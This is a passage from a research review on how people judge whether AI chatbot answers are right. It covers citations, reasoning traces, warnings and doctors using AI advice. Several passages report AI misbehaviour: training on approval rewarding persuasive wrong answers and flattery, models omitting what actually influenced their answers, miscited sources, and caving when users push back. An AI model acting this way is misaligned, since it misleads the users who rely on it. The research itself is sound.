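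Two of the paper's other conclusions are also doubtful. It takes a fall in the machine-authorship ratings early in each session as a sign that people were learning to spot AI text. But lower ratings mean "more human", so the fall by itself shows only that people began to see more of the fragments as human. The paper also suggests that detection gets harder as models improve, because people rated GPT-4's text the most human-like, with an average of 0.20. But GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, averaged 0.47, close to several weaker systems.

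These data don't test the idea behind the title, but it could still be right. If people come across more false text and can't tell it from the rest, they have good reason to trust text less.

### What do people do in their own chats?

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked at conversations that people had started themselves, whereas people in a laboratory discuss questions that someone else has chosen. They took 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message from two large collections, one of chats that users had shared publicly and one of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to release for research.

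In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that somebody could check. A language model classified each reply as checking, challenging or accepting the answer. For example, if the chatbot gave a deadline for an application, a user who asked where the date came from or whether the chatbot was sure would be checking, one who said that the notice gave a different date would be challenging, and one who carried on with the application would be accepting. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these replies.

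That is a good deal of visible doubt, but the other 71.3% are not all cases of belief, because "accepting" means only that the reply showed no doubt. A user who confirms the deadline in another tab and returns with her next question is counted the same way as one who never doubted it. A user who finds that the date is wrong counts as challenging if she says so, but isn't counted at all if she never replies. The collections also leave out everyone who acted on a chatbot's last answer without replying, which may be where much of the reliance happens.

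The 28.7% figure is uncertain. A human coder reviewed a sample of the model's labels and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how much doubt the model had missed. People may also be more likely to share a chat publicly if the chatbot said something foolish. And the researchers didn't assess which answers were correct, so the figure can't show whether users questioned the incorrect ones.

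Doubt was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were most common when people wanted technical help (14%) or information (12%), and least common when they wanted help with writing (5%). This would make sense if people need a reason to doubt an answer, because they can tell that an answer was wrong when the code won't run, but not when a paragraph is merely dull. But people who ask for technical help may also be more demanding to begin with.

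A user who questioned one answer was about 25 percentage points more likely to question the next. Most of that gap arose because some conversations contain more doubt throughout. When Biswas and Lin compared replies within the same conversation, the estimated gap ranged from slightly below zero to about eight points. Catching one doubtful answer seems to make people only a little more suspicious of the next. Similarly, the students who rejected the adviser's false arguments then trusted it on the fifth question.

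These records are only indirect evidence of how often people check AI answers, and better evidence is scarce. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies in which people used an AI system for tasks such as choosing a car or diagnosing a patient. Nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on wrong answers, but few measured whether people doubted the answers or tried to check them. A user can doubt an answer but follow it because checking is too much trouble, or check it and miss the error. A study that records only final decisions can't distinguish either case from blind belief. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that researchers have not yet shown whether people scrutinise chatbots from companies and public bodies less than ordinary sources such as a web search.

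In one study, members of the public used capable language models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. People with a model's help identified the conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using whatever sources they normally would. If they had described the whole case and copied the answer, they should have matched the models. Some may have left out important symptoms, and others may have read the right answer but not used it.

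Biswas and Lin also found that about 31.9% of chatbot answers referred to research, experts, official reports or some other outside authority, while only 1.33% included a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because a small manual check found that about a third of the answers the software flagged didn't appeal to an authority. Allowing for that error, answers that appealed to an authority would still outnumber those with a web address by about 16 to 1. The chatbots may also have displayed some links that the saved records left out. A user who reads that "experts agree" and sees no link can only ask the same chatbot for its evidence or leave the conversation to look for it. If she leaves, the count of users who checked will not include her.

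## Do the features that make an AI answer convincing show that it is correct?

A user who doesn't check an AI's answer elsewhere has to judge it by how it reads. People may be more likely to believe an answer that is fluent, long or confident, or that comes with reasons, links or a display of the steps that led to it. But each of these features helps them judge whether the answer is correct only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones.

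An invented example shows how a feature can help people judge whether a person's answer is correct but not whether an AI system's is. A human adviser is right 80% of the time. He gives a polished answer in 80% of the cases where he is right and 40% of the cases where he is wrong. An AI system is also right 80% of the time, but it gives a polished answer in 95% of cases, whether it is right or wrong.

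| Invented example, 100 answers each | Polished and right | Polished and wrong | Chance that a polished answer is right | Chance that an unpolished answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human adviser | 64 | 8 | 89% | 57% |
| AI system | 76 | 19 | 80% | 80% |

Polish has a likelihood ratio of 2 for the human and 1 for the AI system. Someone who has learned from human advisers how strongly polish indicates correctness will give the AI system's polished answers an 89% probability of being correct, when she should have stayed at 80%.

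### Length and confident wording

Fluency makes statements seem truer, but Blanchard and colleagues point out that a language model's correct and invented answers can be equally fluent. Length and wording are easier to study because researchers can vary them.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people in the United States answers from language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. For some participants, the researchers varied whether an answer came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one (24 to 34 words), or only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

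People were more confident that an answer was right when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and counting how often the right one got the higher rating. Guessing would give 50%. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, a difference too small to matter.

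The researchers chose the length of each explanation without regard to whether the answer was correct, yet people still responded to length. Because of this design, the experiment can't show whether long answers are more often right in ordinary use.

They varied the wording in the same way, having the models say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People trusted the "sure" answers much more than the "not sure" ones. That would be sensible if the wording indicated how likely an answer was to be correct, but here it didn't, because each question came with every wording.

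A language model assigns each possible answer a probability that users don't normally see, and the models' wording could have reflected it. In the same kind of paired comparison, using this probability to pick the right answer worked about 75% of the time for the exam questions and 78% for the trivia. People who read the models' ordinary explanations picked the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time.

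When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's probability, people's judgments improved. Confident wording could help people recognize correct answers if developers tied it to that probability. But the researchers selected these ratings after the experiment, and participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve. The models are also old, and newer ones may hedge more appropriately without developers making this change.

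Participants did not improve their accuracy by overruling the models. On the exam questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### Explanations and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources in a preregistered experiment with 308 US adults. Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from an invented AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Nobody told them how accurate Theta was or whether their own answers were correct.

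The table gives the percentage who ended up with Theta's answer.

| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta right | 67 | 78 | 73 | 80 |
| Theta wrong | 78 | 83 | 68 | 77 |

When the AI gave only an answer, people followed it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Without sources, adding an explanation increased agreement by 11 percentage points for right answers and 5 for wrong ones. With sources, the increase was about 7 points for right answers and 9 for wrong ones. Explanations also made people more confident in their answers and less inclined to ask a follow-up question.

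The researchers had asked ChatGPT to write an explanation for every one of Theta's answers, right or wrong, so the presence of an explanation could not show which answers were right. This setup was artificial but close to ordinary use, where chatbots seldom give an answer without explanation. There too, having an explanation is weak evidence that an answer is right.

The content of the explanation can be more useful. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. A reader can spot this contradiction without knowing anything about Brazil, because 213 million is only about half of 430 million.

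Participants followed 83% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent, 70% of those whose explanations contradicted themselves, and about 73% of those with no explanation. A contradiction therefore did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of having an explanation.

Although a contradiction is strong evidence of an error, its absence is only weak evidence that an answer is right. In this set, all the explanations for right answers were consistent, but so were nine of the 12 for wrong answers. If those proportions held generally, a consistent explanation would raise the 80% adviser's chance of being right to only 84%. Even that estimate rests on just 24 explanations, and the model may have contradicted itself more than usual because it had to defend answers that the researchers knew to be false.

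How people think of an AI system may affect whether they rely on its answers when they are inconsistent. In a follow-up with 604 people, Chen, Kim and colleagues found that those who had watched a short video presenting language models as machines were less likely to rely on inconsistent answers (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 2026).

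Users can also compare one answer with the next. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. The participants then retried the questions with prompts such as "Explain how confident you are in the answer". Across 47 retries, they became more confident 19 times and less confident eight times, but changed their answer only three times. Some said they had become more confident because ChatGPT repeatedly gave the same answer.

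The study was too small to show how much repetition matters, and it did not measure whether repeated answers are more often right. Asking one model twice is not like asking two independent witnesses, because a model that has picked up a common mistake from its training text will probably repeat it. If the model is guessing, its answers may vary, and then a changed answer is a useful warning. But Kim and colleagues note that models often change their answers just because a user challenges them, so a user who says "I think you are wrong" can't infer much when the model agrees.

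### Links that people seldom open

Adding sources moved people in the right direction in both halves of Kim's experiment, perhaps because a link leads to something the chatbot didn't write. When answers came without explanations, sources raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%.

The sources helped because of what they contained. When Theta gave sources, it linked to three real and relevant pages, most of which seemed accurate, so a participant given a wrong answer could find a page that disagreed with it. Forty-five participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when a source contradicted it. Another 29 wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no sources. This did not help them, because Theta's right answers lacked sources as often as its wrong ones.

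Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one still gave the wrong answer most of the time, though they were correct more often (37%) than those who had links but didn't open them (24%). The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway.

An irrelevant link can reassure people nearly as much as a relevant one if they don't open it. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built a website where 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted each answer. The site added zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations relevant to the answer, and others saw random ones from other people's questions.

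Ding and colleagues report that people trusted AI answers more when they had citations, but that five citations increased trust no more than one did. Even random citations increased trust, though less than relevant ones. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%, and they trusted those 193 less. It isn't clear whether checking lowered their trust or whether they checked because they already had doubts. Even the relevant citations weren't used to produce the answers. The study's site found them afterwards by searching Google for ChatGPT's text.

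The experiment measured trust, so it doesn't show how many people would have acted on an answer with a random link. Random links exaggerate a real problem with AI citations. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange advice sites to ten models that could search the web. They had another language model compare each citing sentence with the page it cited. In 30.6% of the 761,495 citations, the sentence did not reflect the page. The rate was 12.3% for the best model and 44.9% for the worst. Most cited pages supported the sentence either fully or not at all.

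Citing a respectable source did not guarantee that an AI represented it accurately. GPT-5 often cited official institutions, but 42.3% of its citations did not reflect what was on the page. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had a 12.3% failure rate, even though nearly a third of its citations were to blogs and social media. A government agency's web address may therefore be a poor guide to whether the page supports the AI's answer.

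These rates depend on one small model's ratings, although they agreed well with human judges' ratings on a sample. The researchers could retrieve only 58% of the cited pages. A claim can also be true even if the cited page doesn't support it, so 30.6% is not the share of answers that were wrong.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, come closer to connecting the two. They collected 225 facts that had changed since the models' training ended, such as who runs a company or which club a footballer plays for. A model that relies on its training will give the old answer. The researchers asked the models for sources and checked whether the cited pages contradicted their answers. The cited page contradicted the answer for 6 of 694 citations (0.9%) in up-to-date answers and 27 of 33 (81.8%) in outdated ones.

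So for these questions, whether the cited page agrees with the answer is an excellent cue. For the adviser who is right 80% of the time, the chance that he is right drops to about 4% if his source contradicts him and rises to about 96% if it doesn't. The calculation relies on only 33 citations for outdated answers, and the choice of questions partly explains the result, because any current page will contradict an outdated answer. Other kinds of mistake may be harder to catch this way.

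The reader gets this evidence only if she opens the page, since the link looks the same in both cases, and even then the page may not help. On 8 August 2026, the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's lighter models, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It said yes and cited PayPal's own website, but it had relied on an outdated article there. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March. A reader who followed the link would have had to notice the article's age to catch the error.

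A chatbot that says it has searched the web may not have read what it found. Luna had run one search, received 18 results and opened none of them, so it answered from the short extracts shown under each result. With its normal web search, Luna relied on extracts alone in 53.6% of the cases where it searched. In a controlled test of seven model set-ups, answers based only on such extracts were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened.

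### Does visible reasoning help?

Many current systems write out steps, known as a reasoning trace, before they answer, which tends to make the answer more accurate. Some show users the trace, and others show a summary.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this display encourages deference. A trace with phrases like "upon reconsidering the evidence" sounds like a person thinking, so readers may treat the system as something that can think, and therefore as something that could think for them. Lack and colleagues don't claim that this is enough. We know that other people can think, but we wouldn't let most of them work out a dose of medicine for us. The reader must also believe that the system knows more than she does, and she gets that belief from AI's reputation.

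They support the argument with other people's research and report no experiment of their own. The early part of the argument has some independent support. Chen's group found that people who saw a video presenting language models as companions attributed more mental capacities to the models. That doesn't show that a reasoning trace has the same effect, or that the effect leads people to accept more answers.

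In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how reasoning traces affect people's judgments. They used answers from DeepSeek R1, a model whose traces are public, to hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

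| What participants saw | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0 | 58.0 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, which is what a useful explanation should achieve. Only the argument written afterwards increased acceptance of both. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces make people accept answers "regardless of their correctness". But each group had 25 people, so every figure in the table comes from about 100 judgments, and differences of a few points mean little. The safest reading is that traces made people more trusting overall, with some sign that the extra trust went to the right answers.

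After each problem, participants said whether the trace had helped them understand how the AI system reached its answer. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when the trace seemed helpful and 36% when it didn't. The published figures imply that the answer was right about 55% of the time when the trace seemed helpful and 44% when it didn't. Traces that seemed helpful were only slightly more common with right answers than with wrong ones, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, but participants evidently treated them as a strong sign that the answer was right.

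People may also judge an AI's reasoning by whether they agree with its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in chains of reasoning and found that people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer. Those who agreed were also less likely to spot the errors. People who judge reasoning this way can't use it as an independent check on the answer.

A model's explanation of its answer may not mention what influenced it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into models' reasoning traces and found that this changed their answers. When asked to explain the changed answers, the models left out the most extreme hints more than 90% of the time. A user who asks "Why did you say that?" may therefore get a fluent explanation that omits the real cause.

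### What training on approval rewards

Developers train chatbots partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer and adjusting the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Kim and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why chatbots justify their answers unprompted, since people tend to prefer longer and more detailed replies.

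The method rewards true answers to the extent that people can recognise them. When they can't, they judge by visible features, such as a careful tone or a row of links. If those features win approval, wrong answers that have them are rewarded too, and the model learns to add them to all its answers, even if nobody designed it to deceive. Right answers may already have had them most of the time, so wrong answers change more. In the invented example, the share of wrong answers that are polished would rise from 40% to 95%, and polish would no longer help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

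On the public website Search Arena, visitors asked their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed chatbots that search the web, and voted for one. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from the spring of 2025. Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win. The researchers then checked the cited pages in about 800 conversations. Citations that supported the claim were positively associated with winning (a coefficient of 0.285), but irrelevant citations were associated with it almost as strongly (0.273).

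These are correlations. A longer answer may have contained more of what the user wanted, and the preference for length was less than half as strong when people were looking up a simple fact. Still, voters rewarded irrelevant links almost as much as relevant ones. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) also found that voters had no significant preference for answers that cited higher-quality news outlets.

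Different voters may reward different things. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, voters clearly preferred citations that supported the claim, perhaps because they knew the literature or were more willing to look at it. If so, approval makes a cue less reliable mainly where voters don't check, which is also where users most need a reliable cue.

Votes show what a model would gain by learning to please people, but not how much any particular model has learned to do so. Palod and colleagues cite research in which training models to be more helpful and warm made them less accurate and more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. But people often recognise a wrong answer, and training on their choices can then improve accuracy. The same training could make a model right more often but its remaining mistakes harder to spot.

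### What if the answers are usually right?

Even if the visible cues are poor signs of correctness, one can still defend trusting AI systems. If a model is right often enough, people can do well by accepting all its answers, just as listeners in Levine's account do well by believing people who are mostly honest.

The accuracy figures partly support this reply. With web search, the seven set-ups that Walters and colleagues tested were right on 86% to 95% of direct questions about recently changed facts, excluding cases where a model declined to answer. Luna scored 93.5% with its normal web search but only 23% without search, because it had learned the old facts. The models that Steyvers's group studied scored only 50% to 63%, but that study deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so the difference between the two sets of figures doesn't measure progress.

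If a model is right 93.5% of the time, people would do better to accept all its answers than to judge them by impression. Palod's participants, when they saw DeepSeek R1's full reasoning, accepted 75% of its right answers and rejected 46% of its wrong ones. People who judged the more accurate model's answers at those rates would be right about 73% of the time, some 20 percentage points below what they would get by accepting everything.

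Good cues remain valuable to someone who can check some answers but not all of them. In the invented example, the human adviser gives 28 unpolished answers out of 100, and these contain 12 of his 20 mistakes. If his client looks up those 28 and corrects what she finds, eight mistakes remain. The AI system also makes 20 mistakes, but she can't tell from its answers which ones to look up. Checking 28 at random would catch five or six mistakes, leaving about 14. If the AI system were right 90% of the time, it would make only ten mistakes, and the same random check would leave about seven. Ten points of extra accuracy can therefore slightly more than offset the loss of this cue.

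That comparison wrongly treats all mistakes as equally bad and equally likely on every subject. Among the open models that Walters and colleagues tested, sports answers were outdated 20.2% of the time when they were based only on search extracts, and 2.1% of the time when the models cited a page they had opened. Most of the questions behind the average also required the model to end with a fixed answer line, which allowed it to say that it could not verify the claim. In a separate check, this requirement made Luna 17.5 points less likely to endorse a false claim, so ordinary chats may contain more errors than the test did.

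The wording of a question can also affect the answer. A user who asks a model to confirm that Alex Chriss runs PayPal, instead of asking who runs it, gives the model a wrong answer to agree with.

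## What helps people reject wrong AI answers and keep right ones?

Designers have tried to help users judge AI answers by adding warnings, hedged wording, links, extracts and explanations. Studies of these features often measure only whether people follow fewer wrong answers. But users are also worse off when they reject right answers, so a fair comparison has to count both mistakes.

Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A user who accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones keeps 72 right answers and rejects 2 wrong ones, so she decides correctly 74 times. The table compares her with three other users.

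| Invented example, 80 right answers and 20 wrong | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of all answers | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Sees a warning, accepts 70% of all answers | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Has a tool, accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The warning reduces overreliance, from 18 wrong answers accepted to 14, but it also makes the user reject 16 more right ones. It therefore helps only if accepting a wrong answer is more than four times as bad as rejecting a right one. The warning makes her doubt every answer a little more, whereas the tool helps her tell right answers from wrong ones, and only the user with the tool does better than someone who accepts everything.

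### Warnings and hedges

A line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" appears under both right and wrong answers, so it can't help a user tell which ones to doubt. In the research that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Medical students who saw that line followed the chatbot's diagnostic advice about as much as students who didn't. In another study, drawing people's attention to sources made them more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims written by AI.

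Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways to help people rely on AI advice only when it is right. Each of the 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which could be good or bad, and answered again, with a bonus for being right. Some people saw a disclaimer with the advice, some saw the words the model had been unsure of highlighted, and some saw advice that implied an answer without stating it.

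These remedies reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people follow both good and bad advice less often, as the warning did in the invented example. The disclaimer helped people choose better when to follow the advice on the logic questions, but not on the jars. Implied answers made people better at keeping their own right answers but took much longer to read. Highlighting had the least effect, perhaps because it is easy to misread. A highlighted word may reflect uncertainty about whether to write "big" or "large" rather than uncertainty about the fact.

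Specific warnings look more promising than general ones. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment with three kinds of task in which people learned where an AI system tended to fail. They became better at catching its errors and deciding when to rely on it. A user who knows that a chatbot is often out of date on sports results can doubt those answers and still accept its spelling advice.

Hedged wording could do the same for individual answers. People rely less on an answer when the model expresses doubt in the first person, according to research cited in *Is That Clear?* (2026). Whether this helps depends on which answers the model hedges. Suppose it hedges 12 of its 20 wrong answers and 8 of its 80 right ones. A user who rejects every hedged answer and accepts the rest decides correctly 84 times out of 100. If the model instead hedged 20 answers at random, about 4 of them would be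 wrong and 16 right, and she would decide correctly only about 68 times.

### Source text, passages or an explanation?

A user can also compare an answer with the text it came from. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested how best to help people do this when an AI system extracts facts from documents. Researchers and lawyers use such tools to turn large numbers of papers into tables, and someone then has to check the entries.

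The study had 162 participants in the United States, in three groups of 54. Each participant saw 15 answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The answers covered where the reported research took place, what technology it used, what threatened the animal, and what the researchers found and recommended. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The experimenters edited the wrong answers to match the right ones in format and detail, so participants couldn't spot them by style. For example, one article reported that feeding the predators of the capercaillie, a Scottish grouse, had cut raids on its nests from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer was that breeding success had risen by 35%.

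The first group could open the full article. The second saw the three paragraphs that a standard search method picked for sharing the most relevant words with the answer. The third saw an explanation written by a language model.

| Participants could open | Seconds per answer | Judged correctly (%) | Answers accepted (%) | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
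| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7 | 71.5 | 91 | 26 |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1 | 64.7 | 84 | 19 |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8 | 86.5 | 98 | 60 |

The last two columns are approximate and follow from the two before them. If *R* is the share of right answers that people accepted and *W* the share of wrong ones, then 0.7*R* + 0.3*W* is the share of all answers accepted, and 0.7*R* + 0.3(1 − *W*) is the share judged correctly. Adding these two known shares cancels *W* and leaves 1.4*R* + 0.3, which gives *R* and then *W*.

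People who read explanations were fastest, but they missed about 18 of every 30 wrong answers, compared with 8 for people who read the full article and 6 for those who read the passages. They also accepted nearly every right answer, so overall accuracy differed too little between the groups to rule out chance (p = .08). They were no less confident in their judgments than the other groups, and they trusted the AI system that had produced the answers more (5.4 out of 7, against 4.1 and 4.3).

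Irons and colleagues suggest that passages help because they provide the evidence and leave the decision to the reader, while an explanation recommends a decision. That fits older research on automation, in which people who leave a decision to a machine become worse at noticing its mistakes. The instructions may also have contributed, because participants read that a different AI would check whether each answer was correct. But the explanations came from the same model that had written the answers, and the researchers had told it to justify each one. It sometimes produced arguments against a wrong answer anyway, but participants had good reason to give its verdict more weight than it deserved. The study therefore doesn't show how people would do with a model that actually checked for errors.

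People who saw passages rejected 16% of the right answers, while people who saw the full article rejected 9%. The three paragraphs they saw may have left out something they needed to confirm an answer. For answers about places and technologies, the kind of support made no detectable difference to accuracy. For answers that listed or summarised several things, people with the full article did better than people with explanations.

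The best kind of support depends on how often the system is wrong. If the rates at which people accept right and wrong answers stayed the same but the system was right 95% of the time, people would decide correctly about 90 times in 100 with the full article, 84 with passages and 95 with explanations. But they would also be right 95 times in 100 if they accepted every answer without reading anything.

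The study also shows only what happens when people look at the support, because the researchers dropped the data for any article where a participant had mostly ignored it. In ordinary use many people ignore it, as Kim and colleagues found with links.

Showing people a model's arguments for both possible answers may help them reject its wrong ones. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants who saw both sets of arguments were more accurate than others when the model's own guess was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and they found no evidence that people working with the model did better than the model alone. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people used model-written analysis while deciding whether to follow another AI system's predictions of income or reoffending. The analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the predictions.

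### Does it help to answer first?

Users who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's will notice if the two disagree. Bo and colleagues had everyone answer first because they thought that people who see a question and the advice together have little reason to work on the question, which would exaggerate overreliance. But GPT-4.5 still persuaded many students to abandon answers they had already recorded, so answering first is not always enough.

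In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors work through written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with the doctor's. The AI gave its opinion before the doctor in one group and after the doctor in the other. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could easily be chance. They scored 75% with conventional resources alone. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (p = .026).

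One likely reason is that the doctors' answers influenced the AI. The second-opinion group pasted their own diagnoses into the system before it answered. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's first diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the AI had been given them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. A doctor who finds her whole list repeated may take the match as confirmation, even though the system has partly copied her. Answering first gives her an independent check only if she doesn't give the AI her answer until it has produced its own.

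The trial provides little evidence about wrong advice, because its scores don't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. In the second-opinion group, consulting the AI raised scores on the final decisions in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

*Is That Clear?* cites research in which prompts that make people stop and think reduced overreliance on AI, but people liked them less. A company that wants its chatbot to be popular therefore has a reason to leave these prompts out.

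### Does expertise protect doctors?

Doctors can compare a suggested diagnosis with what they know about the disease, so they should be harder to mislead than people asking about an unfamiliar subject. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

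Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for their reasoning, while those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The gap was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if scores on the other half were unaffected, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where it appeared. The trial had no group without AI and none without the course, so it can't show whether bad advice left doctors worse off than no advice, or whether the course helped.

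An earlier mammogram study, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, compared doctors with different amounts of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 scans with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but didn't eliminate it. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

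Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied both the acceptance of wrong AI answers and the rejection of right ones. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that searches and cites medical texts, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

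Doctors switched to CORA's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. So they could tell right answers from wrong ones, but not very well. Judging from the published figures, CORA was right about 88% of the time on the questions that three doctors had rated. Doctors who had copied its answers would probably have done better than 82.6%.

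Whether the doctor thought a citation supported CORA's answer made a large difference.

| | Doctor saw a supporting citation | Doctor saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

In these disagreements, doctors saw support for 71% of CORA's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. Seeing support was therefore only weak evidence that an answer was right (a likelihood ratio of about 1.5), yet doctors mostly followed CORA when they saw support and mostly didn't when they saw none. The second row is based on only 48 decisions, and the judgments weren't randomly assigned, so doctors already half convinced by CORA's answer may have read its citations more generously.

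Doctors did better when they saw a separate accuracy rating for the AI's advice on each case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors, all with AI training, saw ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests, along with a traffic light for each case. Three language models from different families rated the advice's accuracy, and their average rating set the light's colour. The doctors who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

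The traffic light probably produced most of the benefit, since a single figure for past accuracy can't show which of the six answers to doubt. But the doctors saw both, so the trial can't separate their effects. It also reports only one overall score, which doesn't show how much good advice the doctors rejected. Other models may also catch planted errors more easily than mistakes a model makes by itself, since they may make some of the same mistakes.

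Experts can also reject advice that is right. Medical Economics reports that in roughly 75% of studies on algorithm aversion, people overrode an algorithm's advice even after learning that it was more accurate than they were. The tendency is reportedly strongest among highly trained experts. Training that only made doctors more suspicious could lead them to reject more correct advice.

### When is an answer worth checking?

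None of these remedies lets a user recognise every wrong answer, so she also has to decide which answers to look up. Checking pays if

error rate × cost of an error × chance that the check finds it > cost of checking

Suppose a wrong answer would cost her $200, a check would catch it 80% of the time, and the check takes $5 worth of her time. Checking is worthwhile if the error rate is above 5 / (200 × 0.8), or about 3.1%. If an error would cost only $10, the threshold rises to 62.5%, and she shouldn't bother checking any reasonably good system. At $10,000, it drops to 0.06%. For the traveller, missing the Edinburgh train might mean an hour's delay, while reading the departures board might take half a minute. If the board is always right, she should look at it whenever the chance of a wrong answer is above 0.8%.

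The rule leaves out false alarms. If the $5 check also made the user reject 5% of right answers, and each of those mistakes cost $10, the threshold would rise from 3.1% to about 3.4%.

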